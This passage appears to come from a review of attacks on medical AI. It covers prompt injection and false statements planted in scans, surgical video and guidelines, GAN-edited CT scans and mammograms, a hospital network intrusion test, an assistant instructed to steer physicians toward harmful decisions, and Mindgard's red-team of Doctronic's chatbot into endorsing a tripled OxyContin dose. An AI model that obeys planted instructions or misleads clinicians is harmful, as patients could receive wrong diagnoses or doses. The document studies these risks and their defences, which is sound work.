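The team also tried Gemini 1.5 but excluded it because its safeguards blocked radiology images. Even without an attack, the other models missed so many cancers that none was fit to read scans alone. All the images showed cancer, so the study could not measure how often the models reported disease in healthy patients.

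The attack needed no gradients, surrogate model or knowledge of the target, and the same instruction worked on all four models. It increased the rate of missed lesions by an average of 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy, 49 for MRI, 58 for CT and 61 for microscope images. With three patients per image type, most of the differences between types could be due to chance.

Making the text harder for people to see sometimes made it harder for the model to read as well. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint dark text on a black background did about as much harm as clear text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% of lesions with clear text and 33% with faint text, while Claude 3 Opus missed 69% and 14%. Since Claude 3 Opus missed 35% without any attack, the faint text probably had no effect on it.

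### False statements without a command

An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short video clips of operations and colonoscopies. The tasks included finding bleeding, polyps or a needle left in the patient, and judging the surgeon's skill. The attacks were mostly false statements, such as a status line on the video reporting that no bleeding was present. The table shows the share of correct answers.

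| Model | No attack | False statement in the prompt | False status line throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

The attack also worked in reverse. When the status line reported bleeding in clips that had none, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Disguising the false text as a readout from surgical equipment reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with the conspicuous status line. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%. There were just ten clips of each kind, so small differences mean little.

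In a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) studied false statements in medical text. They used health myths from social media, invented cases written by doctors, and real discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation. In one note, the false recommendation was to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution.

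Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false information in about 32% of cases overall. The rate was almost 47% for the hospital notes and 9% for Reddit posts. The models accepted false information even though the basic prompt asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, according to a more detailed summary, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. Prompts that appealed to a senior clinician's authority increased acceptance, while those that appealed to a claim's popularity reduced it to roughly one in eight cases.

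The press release describes the study as covering nine models and more than a million prompts, but the detailed summary and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* both give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The notes and the Reddit posts also contained different false claims, so the gap between 47% and 9% does not come from writing style alone. Some Reddit myths may have been easier to recognise.

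When a model follows a command planted in a record, someone other than the user controls its task. This is a different failure from accepting a false statement. It occurs even if the command is medically harmless, and the model could avoid it without medical knowledge by never following instructions found in a record.

When a model accepts a false statement, it is still doing the user's task but with bad evidence. To avoid the error, it has to detect that the statement is wrong, and sometimes it can't. A model may have learned that milk does not treat a bleeding oesophagus, but it cannot detect from the remaining text that someone has deleted a penicillin allergy. A doctor reading the same record could make the same mistake.

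Medical knowledge does not stop a model from writing falsehoods on request either. In *When helpfulness backfires*, models could match the brand and generic names of drugs almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each followed all 50 illogical requests to write false information about those drugs. The most resistant model, Llama3-70B, rejected only 21. These requests came from the user, so they were not injections. The most dangerous scenarios in the Korean study probably exploited both failures, because the attacker's text included invented evidence.

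In a preprint, *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) compared commands and silent falsehoods in a single test. They gave 21 models a patient's case and two versions of a guideline, one genuine and one altered, and asked which was more trustworthy. A model that guessed would choose the altered version 50% of the time. The models chose it 43.8% of the time when it contained a planted command to give it priority, and 54% to 62% of the time when it omitted a warning, contraindication or allergy information or gave a changed dose. The command may have made some models suspicious, while a missing warning leaves no visible sign of tampering.

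Many of the choices had little to do with the content. The models picked whichever version came first in 72.7% of comparisons, and in two-thirds of their wrong choices they described the two versions as equivalent. The preprint's counts for the different types of alteration add up to 12,002, but the study included only 10,500 comparisons, so its figures need checking.

### Measured defences

Clusmann and colleagues tested three defences against hidden instructions. One added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model to act ethically. Another had a second copy of the model check the image for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer if necessary. The third combined the two. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy read the same image, so the hidden instruction could affect it too.

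With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder reduced successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%, or from 35 to 15 if all 54 scenarios counted. The attack was not adaptive, meaning the team had not written it to overcome the reminder. Attackers can easily reword an instruction and try again, so a persistent attacker could succeed more often.

Asking a model to reason step by step also gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether a clip showed bleeding. Under attack, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The team suggests an alarm that goes off when the intermediate steps contradict the final answer. However, o4-mini-high was right about the flow of blood in only 37% of runs, the same rate as for its final answer. If it got both wrong in the same runs, the alarm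 would not go off.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes an experiment with fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. Chatbots often repeated the invented term and explained it confidently, but a one-line warning in the prompt greatly reduced this. The experiment does not show that such a warning would also stop a planted command, or a false recommendation about a real drug.

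Other defences change the system around the model or how the model treats outside text. The developer can mark or encode all text from records and web pages and train the model not to follow instructions in it. Lee, Jun and colleagues cite recent proposals of this kind, including special defensive tokens and mixed encodings, but did not test them. If the model learns this separation from examples, the defence is a learned one, and an attacker can search for wording that defeats it. Even with perfect separation, the model could still treat a false statement in the record as evidence.

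Restricting the model's tools limits what it can do if it follows an attacker's instructions. A model that drafts replies to patients cannot order drugs or open other patients' records if the software gives it no means to do so. This protection works even if the model fails to detect the attack. But in the Korean and oncology experiments, the harm came from the model's answer, which it would produce with or without tools.

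A check against a drug database could catch some of those answers, whether the model had obeyed a command or accepted a falsehood. Separate software would extract the recommended drug and look up whether it conflicts with the patient's conditions or other medicines. In the Korean study, this could have stopped recommendations of thalidomide and methotrexate in pregnancy, and of the painkiller meperidine for a patient whose antidepressant makes it dangerous. Those three scenarios account for 24 of the 102 successful attacks. A list of contraindications would be less likely to catch oxycodone for a tension headache, and it could not detect a missed tumour.

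The software would also have to read the patient's pregnancy status and current drugs directly from the record, because a compromised model might leave them out. The knowledge-graph check by Alber and colleagues shows that comparing answers with a database can work, but it dealt with false medical claims rather than injected instructions. Catching a contraindication also requires facts about the individual patient.

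### Older results and newer models

The newest models in the Korean and surgical studies came out in 2025, and those in the oncology study in 2024. Their failure rates may not apply to models released since then, and comparisons between generations in the same study suggest uneven improvement. A false status line throughout the video lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 52 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 30. In the oncology study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed fewer cancers than the older Claude 3 Opus, but the attack raised its miss rate slightly more than Opus's.

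A model's size may matter as well as its age. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that, in the *Lancet Digital Health* study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted false claims more than 45% of the time on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. There were exceptions, and one model's rate was very low partly because it refused to answer in the required format. If a hospital chooses a small model to save money or to run it on its own computers, that model may therefore accept false claims more often than tests of flagship models suggest.

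The weakness will probably remain after these figures are out of date, because a model that reads instructions and records in one stream has to learn which text to follow. Training can make mistakes rarer, but a low error rate against one wording is weak evidence of how a model will handle another. Claude 3 Haiku refused every time to recommend thalidomide, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it in four of five runs after the researchers had refined their attack. They changed both the model and the attack, so the result does not show that the newer model was weaker.

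## Experiments on clinicians shown manipulated images or advice

Hospitals usually expect a clinician to check a model's output before anyone acts on it. Researchers have tested this safeguard by showing radiologists fake or altered scans and giving physicians deliberately wrong advice. The clinicians often missed the manipulation, although in most of the experiments they were not given information that might have exposed it on a ward.

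### Adding and removing lung cancers

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) edited CT scans to add or remove lung cancers. Edits like these change what the radiologist sees, while the faint perturbations described earlier fool only the software.

The team used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which makes fake images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to make better fakes to get past it. The generator is therefore an attack that learns to defeat a learned defence, and the attacker keeps only the generator after training.

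To alter a scan, the program cut out a small cube, blanked its centre and had a generator fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One generator, trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm across, produced nodules that looked likely to be cancer. Another, trained on harmless nodules under 3 mm, produced healthy-looking tissue. The program then pasted the cube back and added noise to hide any blurring. The training scans came from a free public collection, and each GAN took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

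Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 complete scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers had added cancers to 30 of the scans, removed cancers from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. They then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find fake and removed nodules in 20 more scans.

| Error | Before the warning | After the warning |
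|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed an added cancer as real | 99% | 60% |
| Missed a removed cancer | 94% | 87% |

On the unaltered scans in the first trial, the radiologists were right about all the healthy patients and missed cancer in only one of 30 readings, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. They judged that about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. One radiologist noticed some noise where a cancer had been removed, but none reported anything else unusual.

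The figures after the warning are rough, because each comes from only 15 readings (five patients and three radiologists). The 94% is also uncertain, because the detailed results show that the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of patients whose cancers had been removed from the scans.

The warning helped much more with added cancers than with removed ones. A radiologist can examine a suspicious nodule for signs of forgery, but a removed nodule leaves nothing obvious to examine. Even after the warning, the radiologists identified only 2 of 30 removals and suspected a removal in 5 of 23 places where nothing had been removed.

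Cruder forgeries were easier to catch. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, a radiologist who knew about the attack identified all ten as fake. But the radiologist also called three of ten genuine cancers fake, and took about two hours to read the 20 scans.

The edits also fooled a cancer-detection model that had won a $1 million competition. The model diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had nodules added, and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose scans had nodules removed. A radiologist who consulted the model would usually have received the same wrong answer, and might have become more confident in it.

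### A penetration test in a hospital

An attacker also has to reach the scan before the radiologist reads it. Mirsky and colleagues tested whether they could do this in a working hospital, with its permission. They waited at night until cleaning staff opened the doors, then hid a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the hospital's image network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

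The team scanned a medical dummy to check that it could intercept and manipulate the images. The network transmitted the scan twice, and both copies were readable, although one of the connections was supposed to be encrypted. Within 10 minutes, the team had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The company that supplied the image archive, which had over 2,000 installations, said its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

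The test shows that an intruder could have altered scans in that hospital before a radiologist saw them. It covered only one hospital, several years ago. The radiologists in the reading trials read scans from a public collection, so no one tested the whole attack from break-in to diagnosis. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued a briefing on the threat, *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a few months after the paper appeared.

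### Altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used GANs to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it. They first tested the altered images on a diagnostic model with an AUC of 82%. The model had classified 363 of the unaltered images correctly, and the altered versions fooled it on 251 of these (69.1%). Removing cancerous tissue fooled the model on 42 of 44 images, and adding it did so on 209 of 319.

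Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real. Afterwards, they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them side by side. They then judged 440 new images, again half of them fake. The table shows the share of real and fake images they identified correctly.

| Reader's experience | Fake images, before training | Fake images, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
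|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Two readers caught more fakes after the training, but only the one with 12 years of experience clearly became better at telling fake images from real ones. The reader with 13 years of experience caught 14 percentage points more of the fakes but recognised 16 points fewer of the real images, which suggests that this reader had become more suspicious rather than more skilled. The least experienced reader caught far fewer fakes than before.

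False alarms were also common in an earlier session, when the readers judged 100 images without knowing that all of them were real. Three of the five readers recognised only 53% to 60% as real. The researchers had reduced the resolution of every image, which may have made real mammograms look odd. The readers had studied 100 real images at this resolution beforehand, but that may not have been enough practice.

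Zhou and colleagues did not ask the radiologists for a diagnosis. A radiologist could mistake an altered mammogram for a real one and still consider the added tissue harmless, so the share of undetected fakes is not the misdiagnosis rate.

### Newer synthetic images

According to *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a user can now add or remove lesions in real scans with high fidelity by describing the change in words. Most recent reader studies, however, use entirely synthetic images.

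The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. In the first part, the radiologists rated the quality of real and ChatGPT-generated X-rays without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41%, probably 7 of the 17, mentioned AI-generated images. Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% correctly on average, and individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%.

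The 41% appears to be a share of radiologists and the 75% a share of correct answers, so the two figures don't measure how much the warning improved detection. They do show that most of the radiologists didn't suspect fake images until they were warned. The radiologists also diagnosed about 92% of both real and fake images correctly, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal.

In a larger study by Cronshaw and Williams, 182 radiologists looked at 20 synthetic and 10 real images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that they recognised 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. They correctly classified 91% of X-rays and 70% of CT images, but 30 images are too few for a reliable comparison.

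Other researchers have reported lower detection rates for more specialised scans. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, four expert readers did no better than chance at telling synthetic scans from real ones. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of synthetic brain scans and 16.7% of real ones as synthetic. Detection also depends on how the images were generated. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* found that gastroenterologists easily spotted images from an older kind of GAN but struggled with those from diffusion models, a group that includes Stable Diffusion.

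More experience generally did not help the readers in these studies, but specialist knowledge sometimes did. Musculoskeletal radiologists did better than other specialists in the RSNA study. In Cronshaw and Williams's study, radiologists judging images from their own field were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the others.

These studies test whether an image looks real, not whether it would pass as a scan of a particular patient. Comparing a fully synthetic image with the patient's earlier ones could expose it, as it could a swapped scan. The results for synthetic images may therefore overstate the threat from replacing a whole scan, and they are little help in judging how well radiologists would spot a skilful edit.

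### An assistant instructed to mislead

Zhou and colleagues suggest that experts could easily catch an attack that fools only the software, because the software's answer would not match the image. Catching it depends on clinicians trusting their own judgement over the software's. Experiments with misleading advice give reason to doubt that they would, although most used written cases instead of scans.

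The largest experiment appears in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, an October 2026 preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions in anonymised cases while talking to an AI assistant.

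Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to steer the physician towards harmful choices in one condition and correct choices in the other. Experts had agreed beforehand which choices were harmful and which were correct. The table shows the results for 2,485 targeted decisions.

| Outcome | Helpful assistant | Misleading assistant |
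|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The remaining decisions, 15% with the helpful assistant and 26% with the misleading one, were neither correct nor among the harmful choices the assistant promoted. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 reported something unusual, but their suspicion came too late or was too weak to prevent every harmful choice. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

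Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and the authority to make the final decision are not enough to protect patients. Their results support this for the situation they created, but the preprint has not been peer reviewed. They also gave the model its harmful instructions themselves, so the experiment simulated a compromised assistant but did not test how someone would compromise one. A malicious standing prompt, as in the NIH experiments, would be one way. The 49% is therefore not the chance that a hospital's assistant will lead a physician to harm a patient.

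The comparison also exaggerates how much worse the misleading assistant was than no assistant. The helpful version steered physicians towards the right answer, so without it they might have made fewer than 83% of decisions correctly. A group working without an assistant would have shown how much of the gap came from the misleading advice and how much from the lack of helpful advice.

### Training and trust in wrong advice

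In a smaller trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to a newsletter by Patel, the errors affected three of the six cases.

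The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians against bad advice. Because both groups had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. On a three-point scale, average confidence was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones, according to EndoAI (2026). Students who received misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence would not have helped a supervisor decide which answers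 to check.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Wrong answers were much less persuasive to participants with more clinical training, but still had some effect. This is compatible with the findings of Barrit and colleagues, who compared physicians with each other rather than with the public. A physician may know enough to reject an ordinary error but still follow an assistant that has been told to argue for a harmful choice.

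### How the experiments differ from practice

What participants knew, what they could check and how often they met manipulation all affect how well they did.

| Experiment | What participants knew | What they worked from | How common manipulation was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues, first trial | Nothing about tampering | Complete CT scans | 60 of 80 scans |
| Mirsky and colleagues, second trial | How the attack worked in general | Complete CT scans | 10 of 20 scans |
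| Zhou and colleagues | That images might not be real | Mammogram images, one at a time | Half the images, after a session with none |
| X-ray study reported by RSNA | Nothing at first, then that some images were synthetic | X-rays | Half the images |
| Barrit and colleagues | Nothing about the assistant's instructions | Anonymised written cases | One of the two conditions |
| ChatGPT trial reported by NEJM Clinician | General weaknesses of AI, from the course | Fictitious written cases | Half the cases, for one of the two groups |

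Participants who expect fakes are probably more alert than a radiologist on an ordinary day, so tests that announce the manipulation may overstate how much a hospital would catch. Frequent fakes also give participants practice that a radiologist who sees one altered scan in a career would not get. In the mammogram study, the reader with seven years of experience recognised 60% of real images in the session without fakes and 94% in the next session, where half the images were fake. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing the fakes taught the readers what to look for.

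A lack of context can make clinicians look worse in these experiments than they would be at work. A hospital radiologist can often open last year's scan, read the referral or ask a colleague. Neither Mirsky and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues describe giving the clinicians they tested any of these options. The abstract of the preprint by Barrit and colleagues does not mention access to full records or other doctors, and because the cases were anonymised, the physicians could not re-examine the patients.

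An added cancer would often lead to a biopsy, which could reveal the error, but only after the patient had endured the fear and the procedure. A removed cancer would prompt no further tests, so the error might last until symptoms appeared or someone repeated the scan. The figures for added cancers are therefore more likely to overstate lasting misdiagnosis than the figures for removed ones. An attacker who still controlled the network could also alter the repeat scan. Mirsky and colleagues found that their method could simulate a nodule growing between scans.

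It is harder to judge whether the laboratory setting makes people more careful or less. No patient is harmed if a participant chooses the wrong treatment in a written case, which may encourage guessing. But participants know that someone is studying their decisions, and they may have fewer interruptions than on a ward. The misleading assistant was also unusually hostile. A model that had learned one false claim about one drug would affect far fewer decisions.

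### Warnings, practice and a second reader

Of the measures researchers tested, a specific warning helped most clearly, mainly against added cancers. The evidence that practice helps is weaker. Only one mammogram reader clearly improved. *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* reports that nine cardiologists, none of whom had known about GANs, were close to chance at recognising synthetic heart images, then improved by about 20% on a second attempt. They may have learned the quirks of one generator, which would help less with another.

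If attacks were rare, even a trained reader would wrongly flag far more real images than they would catch fakes. After training, the reader with 12 years of experience recognised 51% of fakes and 97% of real images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, this reader would catch it about half the time and would wrongly flag about 300 genuine images, roughly as many as the noise detector described earlier.

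None of these experiments tested a second reading as a defence, but the results from Mirsky and colleagues suggest what it could achieve. In the first trial, only one of 90 readings correctly rejected an added cancer, so any two of the three radiologists would have disagreed about at most one of the 30 patients. For removed cancers, the three radiologists found signs of disease in two, three and four of the 30 patients. Together they would have found between four and nine, depending on how much their findings overlapped.

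Readers who are already looking for fakes may gain more from working in pairs. Before training, the two best mammogram readers recognised 71% and 35% of the fakes. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would have caught 81% of the fakes, and at least one would have doubted 6% of the real images. However, people often find the same fakes convincing, and a second reader adds little protection against those. In Cronshaw and Williams's study, only 24% of radiologists recognised one synthetic head CT, although the average for synthetic images was 75%.

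A learned detector could act as the extra reader. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents a detector that recognised synthetic images better than human experts did across several types of scan. But *HexMIL* (2026), which presents a detector for altered CT scans, notes that current detectors still struggle with images from generators not used in their training. An attacker could also train a generator against the detector, as a GAN's generator is trained against its discriminator. Digital signatures from the scanner would avoid the need to judge an image by its appearance, but they can't show whether an assistant's advice is deliberately misleading.

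## What has been observed in deployed systems

In the experiments on clinicians, the researchers knew which images and answers they had manipulated, but hospitals looking for real attacks don't have that information.

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context". Their statement is a poor guide to the years since, because they did not describe a search of incident records and were writing before patients began using chatbots built on large language models.

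### What incident records can reveal

Attacks could be recorded in several places. In the United States, manufacturers, hospitals and patients can report faulty medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports along with device recalls. Government agencies issue alerts about security weaknesses in particular products, and independent databases collect press reports of AI failures. Journalists, officials and a security company have publicised cases since 2024, but these don't replace a systematic search of such records and can't show how common attacks are.

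Even a thorough search could miss attacks. A hospital that did not know someone had altered a scan might report only that its software had overlooked a tumour, and a search for "adversarial attack" would not find that report. Device records may also leave out chatbots and billing programs that regulators do not treat as medical devices.

How strongly a search that finds no attacks counts as evidence against them depends on what share of attacks leave a record. Suppose one in 20 does. The chance of finding no record would be 36% after 20 attacks but below 0.01% after 200, so an empty search would be strong evidence against hundreds of attacks but weak evidence against a few. If only one attack in 1,000 left a record, there would be an 82% chance of finding none after 200 attacks. The true share is unknown, though it is probably higher for added tumours than for removed ones.

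### The Doctronic case

Doctronic, a New York company, offers a public health chatbot and video appointments with doctors. In October 2025, it signed an agreement with Utah to test AI that renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). The state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the contract.

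In January 2026, shortly after the pilot began, researchers from the London company Mindgard tested the public chatbot. Mindgard sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how the researchers gave the chatbot announcements from an invented regulator. The chatbot then accepted 30 mg of the opioid OxyContin every 12 hours as the standard starting dose, three times the usual amount.

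The false dose also appeared in a summary that the chatbot wrote for a doctor to read before a video appointment. This is more worrying than the chat itself because the doctor, unlike the user who planted the dose, would see only a professionally formatted recommendation. Mindgard reported that the summary carried over into the same user's later chats, so the false dose returned without a new attack.

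Mindgard did not ask for a prescription or interfere with a real consultation, so its test does not show whether a doctor would have caught the error. In a study by Barrit and colleagues, physicians often followed a misleading assistant, but unlike a written summary, that assistant could steer them throughout a conversation.

Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January. Doctronic's support desk closed the ticket twice that month, and Mindgard published its report on 3 March. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the first press report, described the target as the system powering Utah's refill bot, but noted that the researchers had tested the public chatbot.

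### Whether the refill pilot had the same weakness

Doctronic did not dispute that the chatbot had produced the text. Its co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News that the pilot was "structurally different", and Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also said that the findings did not reflect the pilot system. The table compares the two services, using descriptions from Mindgard, Doctronic and the state.

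| | Public chatbot | Utah refill pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answers health questions and writes a summary for a doctor | Decides whether to renew an existing prescription |
| Source of the dose | The conversation, in Mindgard's test | A photograph of the medicine label, compared with pharmacy records |
| OxyContin | Appeared in the advice and the summary | Excluded, like all controlled drugs |
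| Human check | A doctor reviews any prescription | A doctor approves every renewal in the first phase |
| Tested by Mindgard | Yes | No |

The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), supports much of the company's answer. It allows renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, prohibits new prescriptions and changes to treatment, and lists the permitted drugs, which do not include oxycodone, the active ingredient of OxyContin. Before each renewal, Doctronic must verify the patient's identity, match it to the name on the medicine label and look up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

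These checks should stop a dose invented in conversation if ordinary software enforces them. A program that looks up each drug in a fixed list will reject OxyContin whatever a language model has written. But the contract does not describe how Doctronic built the pilot. It excludes the company's other services, which fits the claim that the two products are separate, though they could still share a model or instructions. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his company could neither prove nor disprove that another version of the chatbot existed.

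Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Mindgard's central finding is credible because Pavelle accepted that users can make a chatbot write unsafe text. His answer about the pilot is also plausible, but Mindgard's test cannot confirm or refute it. The case shows that the public chatbot had a serious weakness, but not that anyone could have used it to obtain a harmful prescription.

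### What the pilot's checks could miss

An invented dose is easier to detect from pharmacy records than a false answer about a patient's health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that these records do not reliably include recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or notes that a doctor has stopped a drug. Suppose a hospital doctor tells a patient to stop taking the blood thinner apixaban because of bleeding, but the prescription is still active in the pharmacy record. If the patient wants to keep taking it and denies any bleeding, the identity, label and dose will all match the record.

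Patients can lie to doctors too, although a doctor who examines them may notice bruises. In most such cases, patients who lie would put themselves at risk, which removes much of the motive. When the pilot began, Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported concerns that patients with an addiction could manipulate the system, although the system excludes commonly abused drugs for pain and attention disorders. Pavelle told MedCity News that he doubted there was a large black market for statins, which lower cholesterol.

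However, a wrong renewal can be dangerous even if nobody would buy the drug. The original list included blood thinners, steroids and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Utah later removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In its memorandum, the office proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, and that the company have current laboratory results on file. Patients would find the laboratory results harder to falsify than their answers.

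In the first phase of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, a doctor has to approve every renewal. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused, citing the doctors' review, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, or about six of every 100 requests.

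These figures are weak evidence of resistance to attack. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so a patient who misled the AI could have misled the doctor in the same way. The doctors are also Doctronic employees, as MedCity News points out.

If the pilot advances, the contract would have doctors check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and later check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If those were chosen at random, a single manipulated renewal would have a 90% to 95% chance of escaping review. If someone obtained ten, the chance that a doctor would review at least one would be between 40% and 65%. Utah has slowed the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can advance, instead of the original 250 in total.

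About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and said the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That claim does not cover attackers, and doctors were still approving every prescription at the time. The contract's cybersecurity section requires measures such as separate test systems and software integrity checks but does not mention adversarial testing of the model, which Pavelle told Axios is part of Doctronic's safety programs.

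### Billing as a motive

Most patients have little to gain from deceiving a refill service, but doctors and hospitals can earn money by influencing an insurer's software. Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* that this motive already shapes the information insurers receive. They cited an estimate that medical fraud is worth $250 billion, and research on doctors who exaggerate how long they gave anaesthesia.

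Doctors can change an insurer's decision without making a false statement, by choosing which accurate billing codes to submit. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse payment for that combination. It recommended billing instead for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

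A doctor may also do this for the patient's benefit. In a hypothetical case from the same article, a doctor is certain that a patient needs oxycodone, but an insurer's risk model would block the prescription, so the doctor adds codes or phrases to the record that guarantee approval.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to treating such changes as attacks. He defines a workaround as an input designed to make a model correct a mistake, the opposite of an adversarial example. The doctor's phrase corrects a wrong refusal if the patient needs oxycodone, but it is an attack if the patient does not. An insurer that has only the claim cannot tell which it is, and even specialists may disagree about what the patient needs.

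In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 claims for an operation are justified. The insurer's model wrongly refuses 45 of these and correctly refuses 90 of the other 100. Doctors then reword all 135 refused claims and get them approved. One-third of the reworded claims are workarounds for wrong refusals, so if each doctor submitted one claim, an insurer that treated every reworded claim as fraud would wrongly accuse 45 doctors.

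Slee also argues that Finlayson and colleagues neglect the conduct of insurers. He quotes an older article reporting a suggestion that some insurers routinely refuse covered treatment, knowing that many doctors and patients will not have time to appeal. The quoted passage presents this as an accusation and gives no evidence that insurers did it deliberately.

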